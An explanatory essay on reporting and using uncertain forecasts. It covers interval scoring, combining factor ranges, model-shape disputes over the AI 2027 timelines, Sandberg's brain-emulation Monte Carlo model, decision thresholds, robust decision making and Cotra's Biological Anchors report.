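Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked them which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent chose the narrower range, although only the wider one contains the true number.

That is a sensible choice for many purposes. Someone who ordered 150 chairs for a meeting of all the members would be nine short, while someone who had only the wider range wouldn't know whether to order 50 or 300. Yaniv and Foster think that people weigh informativeness against accuracy, and that they judge an error relative to the precision claimed. The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" are wrong by a similar number of countries, but the error is about 1.5 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second.

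Readers can see at once how informative a range is, but they must wait to learn whether it is accurate. Yaniv and Foster suggest that this delay pushes forecasters towards narrower ranges. The pressure must be especially strong for estimates of the brain's computing power, since we may never find out which were right. A forecaster who publishes 10^14 to 10^16 will seem to know more than one who publishes 10^12 to 10^18.

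Mandelkern and his co-author use the same trade-off to defend people whose ranges are too narrow. Someone asked to guess the winner of an election names one candidate, even though naming two would be safer, because a guess is supposed to be informative. On this view, a narrow range can be a reasonable guess rather than a sign of overconfidence. This may well explain what people do in experiments, but it doesn't excuse a published 90% range that is too narrow, because anyone who uses that range in a calculation will take the 90% literally.

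Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that the conflict is worst when people know too little to give a range that is both informative and safe. Their participants often gave informative answers in which they had little confidence, even though they could have given wider ones. Participants who were allowed to answer "don't know" could avoid the conflict. A forecaster can likewise say that she has no useful range.

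### The interval score

Statisticians have a way to reward forecasters for both qualities at once. The *interval score* applies to a range from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, so α is 0.2 for an 80% range:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

A range can be scored by adding its width to a penalty based on how far the truth falls outside it. If the truth is inside, the score is just the width. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) contrasts this score with counting how often ranges contain the truth, which does not penalize width.

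For an 80% range, 2/α is 10. Measured in powers of ten FLOP/s, three possible 80% ranges for the brain score as follows:

| 80% range | Score if the truth is 10^15 | Score if the truth is 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | 14 |
| 10^14.5 to 10^15.5 | 1 | 26 |
| 10^10 to 10^30 | 20 | 20 |

The range from 10^14.5 to 10^15.5 is one order of magnitude wide. If the truth is 10^18, it misses by 2.5 orders, which adds 25 points to its score. If the truth had to be either inside this range or 10^18, this range would have the best expected score as long as the chance of 10^18 was below 20%. Above 20%, the range from 10^13 to 10^17 would be better. The range from 10^10 to 10^30 contains the truth in both cases, but it is so wide that it scores worse than 10^13 to 10^17 even when that range misses.

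A forecaster also gets the best interval score on average by reporting her honest range. Suppose she considers raising the top of her 80% range by a tenth of an order of magnitude. The extra width adds 0.1 points to her penalty, but the higher top removes about 1 point if the truth is above the original top. The change therefore lowers her expected penalty only if she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. She does best to put the top where she sees a 10% chance of a higher value, and the bottom where she sees a 10% chance of a lower one.

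We can also calculate the loss from stating a range of the wrong width. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs are reasonable and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The 80% range that reflects her beliefs is then about 2.6 orders of magnitude wide.

| Range she publishes | Expected score |
|---|---|
| A single number (zero width) | 8.0 |
| A quarter of the honest width | 5.8 |
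| Half the honest width | 4.4 |
| The honest width | 3.5 |
| Twice the honest width | 5.2 |
| Four times the honest width | 10.3 |

A range half or twice as wide as it should be still scores much better than a single number. But a range four times too wide scores worse than a single number, so a wider range is not always safer.

A forecaster can give more than one range. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a weighted version of the score that combines ranges at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, with the distance between the median and the true value. Publishing the median and all of these ranges also shows how quickly the forecaster's probabilities decrease away from the median.

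### When nobody will ever learn the truth

Scoring a range requires a true value to compare it with, and the brain estimate may never have one. Forecasters can still practise on questions with known answers. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) develops scores for such practice, including one that, like the interval score, combines the width of a range with how far the true value falls outside it.

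Practice gives her a correction to apply elsewhere. If her 80% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time and her errors follow a bell curve, she needs to make the ranges 2.4 times wider. A first attempt of 10^14 to 10^16 for the brain would become roughly 10^12.6 to 10^17.4. Even that may be too narrow, because quiz questions have agreed meanings and known answers, while people disagree about what the brain estimate should measure.

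She can also test each end of her range separately. For the upper end of an 80% range, she can imagine choosing between two bets with the same prize, one that the true value is above that end and one that she will draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. If she prefers the bet on the true value, her upper end is too low, and if she prefers the bet on the ball, it is too high.

Researchers can test a formula for calculating ranges on invented cases. They choose a true value, work out what data it could produce, and see how the formula's ranges score on average. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) tests several standard formulas for a percentage's range this way. Such a test can show that a formula works when its assumptions are true, but not that they are true of the brain.

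### How the widths of several factors combine

Many estimates multiply several uncertain factors, and the range for the result depends on how the author combines the factors' ranges. Suppose three factors have 80% ranges that span one, one and two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's ranges for synapses, firing rates and operations per spike have these widths, although he doesn't attach probabilities to them.

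Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives a range of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 orders. But each factor has only a 10% chance of being below its low end, so if they are independent, the chance that all three are is one in a thousand. When the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude

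With a median of 10^15, the 80% range would be about 10^13.8 to 10^16.2. The range of four orders of magnitude would have about a 96% chance of containing the truth, so an author who called it an 80% range would be underconfident.

The factor with the widest range contributes most to the width of the combined range. Knowing the exact number of operations per spike would reduce the combined width from 2.4 to 1.4 orders of magnitude, while knowing the exact number of synapses would reduce it only to 2.2.

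All of this assumes that the three factors are independent, so that learning the value of one would tell you nothing about the others. If they always rose and fell together, the combined range would span the full four orders of magnitude. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would span 3.3. The range would be narrower than in the independent case if one factor tended to be lower when another was higher. For example, signals at synapses use energy and the brain has a limited supply, so a brain with more synapses might have to use each one less often.

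Two estimates are often not independent because they share an input. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the forecaster Eli Lifland discusses how long it will take to automate coding completely, and how long after that AI will take to surpass people at everything. Both depend on how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power and research. If automating coding turns out to need little computing power or research, the later stage probably will too. With a four-year range for each period, the range for the total would be 5.7 years wide if the two periods were independent and followed bell curves, but eight years wide if they always moved together.

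Having one person estimate all the factors can have the same effect as a shared input. Someone who tends to assume the brain is simple may choose low values for every factor, and her errors will then add up instead of cancelling out.

### When the formula itself may be wrong

Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An appendix estimates when an AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon such a system would need. A program draws values for the uncertain inputs from lognormal distributions, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to get a range of dates.

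Two months later, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal's strongest objection is to the shape of one of the curves. Lifland had put 45% on exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

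As titotal points out, this would happen on the same date even if today's AI systems could only do tasks that take people a nanosecond. The original model treated the 10% as exact, yet the date is very sensitive to it:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Years until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.75 |
| 92% | 4.7 |
| 95% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 37.5 |

Giving that input its own distribution, as Lifland later did, widens the range of dates but still doesn't allow for curves of a different shape. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit about equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months.

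The choice of curve also determines how much the other uncertainties matter. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. On METR's exponential trend, that difference moves the date from 2031 to 2035. On one version of the faster curve, it moves the date by only about six months, because the curve is almost vertical by then. A forecaster who uses only that curve will get a narrow range and may think she has shown the disagreement is unimportant.

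Without endorsing any of them, titotal drew six curves that each fit the data if you accept a plausible excuse for ignoring some of it. The curves' dates for a superhuman coder range from mid-2026 to 2035, except for one curve that levels off and never gets there. The steepest curve has already proved wrong, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours.

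In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and his colleagues agreed that people can draw many curves through the data, and they corrected several mistakes that titotal and another critic had found. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. As with METR's curve-fitting mistake, the original range couldn't have allowed for these errors.

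They still defend the faster curve. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system ever exists, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also think the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, are useful for many tasks at once, so later doublings should be easier. They answer the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling slower, since the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

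These arguments make faster growth more plausible, but they don't determine when it starts or how strong it is. By August 2026, Lifland had raised his probability of faster growth from 45% to about 90%, but he told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal is sometimes too strict about this. But a stricter standard wouldn't have distinguished between titotal's two fitted curves, because they match past data equally well.

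A forecaster who doubts her model can estimate how much less confident to be in the range it gives. Suppose the model gives a 90% range, and she thinks the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it is wrong, she thinks the range still has a 50% chance of containing the true value. The range then has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of containing the true value, so she shouldn't publish it as a 90% range.

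If she can list the alternative curves, she can give each one a probability, run simulations from each in proportion to its probability, and take the range from the combined results. She should also keep some probability for curves she hasn't thought of. If she gives a 10% chance to a curve on which the superhuman coder never arrives, her central 90% range has an earliest date but no latest one, and she has to publish it that way.

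## When a wide range still settles a decision

A range can be very wide, or have no upper end, and still be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that no company will have a superhuman coder before 2032, but thinks one might never arrive. A government deciding whether it can spend another year drafting a law on such systems needs only the earliest date.

A *decision threshold* is the value of a quantity at which the better choice changes. For an engineer choosing a machine to do the brain's tasks, the threshold is the speed of the machine. If she is sure that the job needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a machine that does 10^18 is fast enough and one that does 10^12 is not. Better neuroscience wouldn't change either answer. She would know that the 10^18 machine is fast enough even if her range were 10^3 to 10^17, which is ten orders of magnitude wider. But with a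 range of only 10^14.9 to 10^15.1, she wouldn't know whether a 10^15 machine is fast enough.

A bound can be enough to settle a decision for the same reason. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reads the Biological Anchors forecast as an attempt to bound when advanced AI will arrive, not to pinpoint the date.

### When the threshold is inside the range

Suppose an engineer can buy a machine for $1 million, and it will return $5 million if it is powerful enough but nothing if it isn't. If the chance that it is powerful enough is p, the expected profit is (5p − 1) million dollars, so the engineer should buy it if p is above 20%.

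With a 50% chance that the machine is powerful enough, buying it is worth $1.5 million on average. If she could find out for certain beforehand, she would buy it only if it was powerful enough. She would then make $4 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $2 million. Perfect information therefore adds $0.5 million, which is the most she should pay for research.

| Chance that the machine is powerful enough | Best choice now | Expected profit now | Expected profit with perfect information | Value of the information |
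|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't buy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Buy | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 95% | Buy | 3.75 | 3.8 | 0.05 |

(The last three columns are in millions of dollars.)

Information is worth something only if it could change her choice, so it is worth most when the probability is at the 20% threshold, not at 50%. Suppose she starts at 50% and can run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a bad result, the chance that the machine is powerful enough falls to 20%. Buying is still no worse than not buying at that point, so the test is worth nothing to her. A test that is right 90% of the time would be worth $0.25 million, because a bad result would lower the chance to 10% and stop her from buying.

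She can't do any of this with a bare range. If she knows only that the job needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a machine that does 10^14 may or may not be fast enough. If the range is a 90% credible interval and her beliefs follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance that 10^14 is enough is about 20%. A fivefold return just makes up for the high chance of failure, so this is almost exactly the slowest machine worth buying at this price, even though it has only a tenth of her median requirement. Another forecaster might give the same range but think that values near the top are much more likely, and on that forecast the engineer should refuse the machine.

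### How growth turns orders of magnitude into years

Many people who ask how much computing power a brain needs really want to know when computers will be able to provide it. If the available computing power grows g-fold every year, it takes

k / log10(g) years

to grow by k orders of magnitude. Growth of 1.4 times a year is about the same as doubling every two years.

| Growth per year | Years for one order of magnitude | Years for four orders |
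|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 6.8 | 27 |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 | 7 |
| 10 times | 1 | 4 |

If two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain differ by a factor of 10,000, the dates they imply are only four years apart when computing power grows tenfold a year. At 40% growth a year, the dates are about 27 years apart.

The growth rate is also uncertain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, compares two estimates of growth in *effective compute*, the computing power available for training AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The Biological Anchors forecast assumed that it would grow 3.6 times a year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7 times. If the target is 12 orders of magnitude away, the faster rate shortens the wait from about 22 years to 12. An error of one order of magnitude in the target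 would change the wait by less than two years at either rate. Someone who wants to predict the date should therefore spend more effort on the growth rate than on the exact size of the target, at least when the target is far away.

The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If growth stops before reaching the target, no predicted date is correct, however late.

### Sandberg's model of when brain emulation will arrive

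Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, accounts for the possibility that growth will stop. Like the AI 2027 forecast, it repeats its calculation with randomly drawn inputs (the "Monte Carlo" of the title), in this case 100,000 times. In each scenario, emulation arrives when three things are ready:

- *Hardware.* The program draws a level of detail from the 2008 roadmap, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and looks up how much computing power that level needs. It also draws a project budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar, and checks when the project could afford its computer.
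- *Scanning.* Serious research starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014, and scanning a human brain takes about ten years more, give or take ten.
- *Neuroscience.* Turning the scan into a working model starts at the same time as scanning, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The arrival date is the year in which the last of the three is ready.

Sandberg's 90% range for the computing power that one dollar will buy in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude, from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second. The top of that range is hard to take seriously, because one dollar would have to buy roughly 300 kilograms of computer running at the physical limit he cites, about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Yet the arrival dates look quite precise, with a median of 2064 and half of them between 2053 and 2080.

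One reason is that growth turns a wide range of computing power per dollar into a narrower range of dates, because the date depends on when the curve crosses the requirement, not on how far it climbs afterwards. Suppose a project needs 10^22 FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for level 5, and has about $30 million to spend, the middle of the budget range on a logarithmic scale. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, the project needs about 3 × 10^8 million instructions per second per dollar. Even the bottom of the range for 2100 is four times that, so the range's width of 37 orders of magnitude doesn't affect whether the project eventually gets its computer.

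The dates also leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computing power levels off before it is sufficient for an emulation. Sandberg calculates the median, 2064, from the other 80%, so the chance of emulation by 2064 across all the scenarios is 40%, not 50%. Even the 40% applies only if brains are computable and scans can capture the relevant details. Otherwise emulation will never arrive, and Sandberg doesn't try to estimate the probability of this.

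The model's other inputs are guesses. The dates would be more spread out if Sandberg had allowed research to start at any time in the next 100 years instead of the next 30. He acknowledges that in many ways the model just combines his own guesses.

### Which of the results are robust

Sandberg ran the model again with different historical data, and a third time with an exponential curve, which never levels off, instead of the S-shaped one.

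| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of arrival dates | Scenarios that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Other data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

Changing the data raises the share of scenarios that fail from 20% to 51%, but it moves the median date among those that succeed by only five years, which makes the median look more reliable than it is. When more than half of the scenarios never produce an emulation, there is no median date across all of them, and the chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%.

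The more pessimistic data give an earlier median, probably because scenarios with slow progress, which would have arrived late, now level off too early and drop out of the calculation.

The second data set also gives a narrower range for computing power in 2100, at 14 orders of magnitude instead of 37. But its median is only about twice what the $30 million project needs, so the threshold is near the middle of the range. This makes the outcome much less certain than in the main version, where almost the whole range is above the threshold.

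Sandberg writes that other data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. The shift from very unlikely to likely does take only a few decades in every version, but the dates change drastically. The exponential curve moves the median 51 years later because it follows the slower long-term trend instead of the faster growth after 2000. The middle half of its dates doesn't overlap with the middle half in either of the other two versions.

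The most robust result is that emulation is unlikely soon. The chance of it arriving before 2040 is 2.4% with the main data and 10% with the other data, and with the exponential curve only a quarter of the dates fall by 2101. All three estimates therefore lead to the same decision for someone who would act only if the chance before 2040 were above 20%, but they don't agree in this way for someone planning for 2080. All three also share Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience, so their agreement about 2040 depends on those guesses.

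The choice of data also changes which technology most often arrives last. With the main data, hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios and neuroscience in 35%. With the other data, these shares are 32% and 51%. This matters for anyone relying on early warning. If hardware arrives last, people will probably have seen working emulations of smaller animals years before, whereas if neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of no apparent progress.

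The 37 orders of magnitude also matter a great deal for how many emulations people could run once the first one works. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, $1 million pays for one emulation at most. If computers have been improving for decades while neuroscientists catch up, the same money might pay for billions. An economist studying how emulations would affect wages would need a much better forecast of computing power than someone who only wants to know when the first one will arrive.

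### From "very uncertain" to "nothing to worry about"

People often treat uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. Alexander named this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People who commit it reason from "we can't predict anything about this" to "therefore, it'll be fine".

He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" in the title). Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He called human extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

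Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of this argument, so he tried several. One is that new inventions have never killed everyone, so extinction is unlikely unless somebody gives a strong argument for it. He answers that the past record depends on what you compare AI with. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have left humanity alive. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out every time. The two comparisons give probabilities near 0% and near 100%, and someone has to argue for one of them. (Neither is a very good comparison, in my reader's-eye terms: an AI system is not a printing press, and it isn't *Homo erectus* either.)

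Another version puts the chance of extinction at about 1% because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, but the number of outcomes we can list doesn't determine how likely each one is. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, traders or missionaries, or they might be long dead, and we could make the danger look as small as we liked by thinking of more harmless possibilities.

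He also rejects the rule that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it exists. He writes that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is less convincing. He says to give a 50% chance to a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". The rule has the same problem as counting stories about aliens. If you know nothing about the colour of a bloxor, you would have to give 50% to red, 50% to blue and 50% to green, which adds up to 150%. He is right, though, that anyone who claims a much lower probability needs a reason other than uncertainty.

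Cowen does offer one such reason. People who argue about the future for a long time may become too pessimistic, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to describe in advance how a complicated society will adapt. This could justify lowering an estimate, but it doesn't show how far to lower it, and the decision may depend on the size of the reduction. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is anywhere from 2% to 30% should therefore take it, despite being very uncertain. If the precaution cost $20 million, the threshold would be 20%, and the same person would need a better estimate.

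False alarms are poor evidence of safety when the danger begins at an unknown point. In a post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. Suppose the harmful dose is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 milligrams from 100 to 1,000. The first dose has a 10% chance of causing harm. If the patient works up safely to 500 milligrams, the doctor has been wrong five times, but the chance that 600 will be harmful is now 20%. Even if she had initially given a 50% chance that the drug was safe at every dose, the risk from the next dose would have risen from 5% to almost 7%.

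### The opposite mistake

Treating the worst value in a wide range as likely is a mistake. If a 90% range for when a technology will arrive runs from 2028 to 2060, there is normally about a 5% chance that it will arrive before 2028. A precaution that makes sense only if that chance is above 10% therefore isn't justified.

One argument for precaution makes this mistake easy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes it for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined there as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Large language models drafted most of this report for RAND, a policy research organisation, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) According to the argument, governments should plan for AGI to arrive early. If it does and they haven't prepared,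 the harm could be severe. If it arrives late, they will only have invested in expertise and testing sooner than necessary.

Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any level of spending. Early preparation can also do more harm than is apparent. Badly designed rules may favour large companies over small ones or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue as a result.

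The argument also fails when a government has to divide its money among several dangers. Pandemics and nuclear war have terrible worst cases too, and a government that spent without limit on one would have nothing left for the others. It has to compare how much each precaution would reduce risk for the money spent, so it needs at least rough probabilities.

### Planning without a best guess

*Robust decision making*, a method that researchers at RAND developed around the year 2000, reverses the usual order of analysis. Analysts usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail:

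1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their options and what they don't know.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They look for the assumptions that separate the runs in which the plan works from those in which it fails.
4. Everyone uses the results to improve the plan or choose another one, and the process starts again.

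The method is for *deep uncertainty*, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

Terrorism insurance shows how a wide range can settle a question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded by guaranteeing to compensate insurers for very large losses. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury said it would. Both had assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

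RAND's analysts let the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay vary from 0% to 100%, rather than predicting it, and ran their model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. Only that share and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses made much difference to the answer. The guarantee, which Congress went on to renew, saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. According to RAND, the two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other payment.

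Most questions don't have such a clear answer. In 2007 RAND also tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. These expensive cases combined much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Any one of these alone was manageable. The agency decided to recycle and store more water, and to check every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand. This reduced the number of expensive cases to 25, without anyone having to agree on a climate forecast.

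Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI. They want governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of choosing the best policy for one predicted date. Some investments, such as building the expertise to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety rules, make sense only if AGI arrives early, so governments should say what they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

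One suggested sign that it is time to reconsider is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. But such a sign has to specify the tasks and the success rate, since AI systems manage much longer tasks in METR's tests than in OpenAI's real research. The report's recommendations call for explicit triggers of this kind, but a later chapter advises against committing to a response in advance, partly because AI has already passed many milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

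### Why scenarios still need probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published the best-known scenarios without probabilities. Its experts wrote 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, refused to give any of them a probability, and said that none was a best guess. Some contributors wanted the panel's next report to include probabilities, arguing that politicians would otherwise invent their own to suit what they already wanted to do.

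Scenarios alone also aren't enough to set priorities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would prevent a loss of $100 billion if AGI arrives before 2030, and the other would prevent a loss of $60 billion if it arrives after 2040. Both scenarios are plausible, and neither programme helps in the other's scenario. To choose between them, the government has to estimate which scenario is more likely, and by how much.

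Even the choice of scenarios involves a judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. But no government prepares for everything it can imagine. A planner who calls one scenario plausible and leaves out another has already set a rough lower limit on the probabilities she will consider.

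Robust decision making has a related problem. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether a measure of robustness is really a measure of probability. If you judge a plan by the share of cases in which it succeeds, you are treating every case as equally likely. The California agency's new plan failed in 25 cases instead of 120, but if those 25 were much more likely than the rest, the risk would have fallen by a smaller proportion than the number of failures did. Mogensen and Thorstad think there may be an answer to this objection. They also point out that the plans made with this method are too recent for anyone to have checked whether it leads to better long-term results.

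Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, still use probabilities, but at the end of the analysis. They first find a plan that works in most scenarios, then calculate how likely the remaining dangers would have to be for another plan to be better. They concede that the usual method, which starts with probabilities, is probably more useful when science can clearly define the problem or when there are few ways to protect against several dangers at once.

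The government with two programmes is in the second situation, since it can't afford both. The first programme is better if an arrival before 2030 is more than 60% as likely as one after 2040, so the government doesn't need an exact probability for either scenario. Experts who disagree about both probabilities may still agree on which programme to fund.

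## The Biological Anchors forecast as a test case

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when AI would become *transformative*, meaning it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model, Biological Anchors, gives a median date of about 2050 with a very wide range. One critic said she should have thrown the model away, while its defenders said people were misreading it. Researchers have since measured how fast computing and algorithms improved, so we can now check some of her inputs.

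### How the model gets from brains to a date

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

To answer the first question, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses, called anchors, at how much computation it would take to produce something like it. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary of her report, gives the median for each anchor and the weight she gave it. The figures are total training FLOP, not FLOP/s.

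| Anchor | What the computation is based on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
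| Neural network, medium horizon | As above for a brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

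Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors. For these, she adapted Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that she multiplied the brain's size by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient. She then used existing networks to estimate how many parameters (adjustable numbers) such a network would have and how many training examples it would need.

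The computation needed for each training example depends on the *horizon*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has made the system better or worse. A system learning to write the next sentence of an essay gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run research projects might have to work for months first. But if a long task breaks down into short ones, a system trained only on the short ones may be able to do it. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

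The combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, as Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. If we add up the weights starting from the lowest anchor, we reach 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median requirement is somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

For the second question, Cotra estimated three rates of change:

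- Spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it is a million times lower.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP was 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At 2.5-fold a year, compute would grow that much in 29 years, reaching the requirement in 2049. The full model also includes a faster increase in spending before 2025, which makes the date earlier, and the limits on later growth, which make it later.

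The full model gives about an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median is 2052, but Cotra reported 2050 because a round number looks less precise.

### The case for throwing the model away

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He wrote it as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

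He illustrates his objection with a joke forecast in which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone estimates that the required IQ is now 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190, and concludes that the world will be in danger in 15 years. The trend could be real, but the forecast is worthless because the 200 is made up. Estimating that number in five different ways, with wide credible intervals, and combining the results wouldn't improve the forecast.

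Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed for transformative AI depends on how much researchers know about building minds, and that nobody can graph that knowledge or say how much computation each level of it would save. In 1988 Moravec predicted roughly when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Yudkowsky, they reached it in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow.

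In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks for credit for showing several calculations and many ways it could be wrong. He refuses because he thinks the extra calculations will probably lead readers "to give more authority to the whole thing". He thinks Cotra should have concluded that the uncertainty was large enough to discard the model, so that it couldn't influence anyone.

He offers no evidence of how readers react, but Barnett gives a supporting example in which a careful reader, Karnofsky, took a result of the model for something more solid. Karnofsky had written that computing power would probably become extremely plentiful this century, and presented this as a conclusion that depended on fewer of the model's assumptions. Barnett replied that it depended mainly on one, how fast the price of computation falls. Under Cotra's own conservative assumptions, nobody comes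 close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

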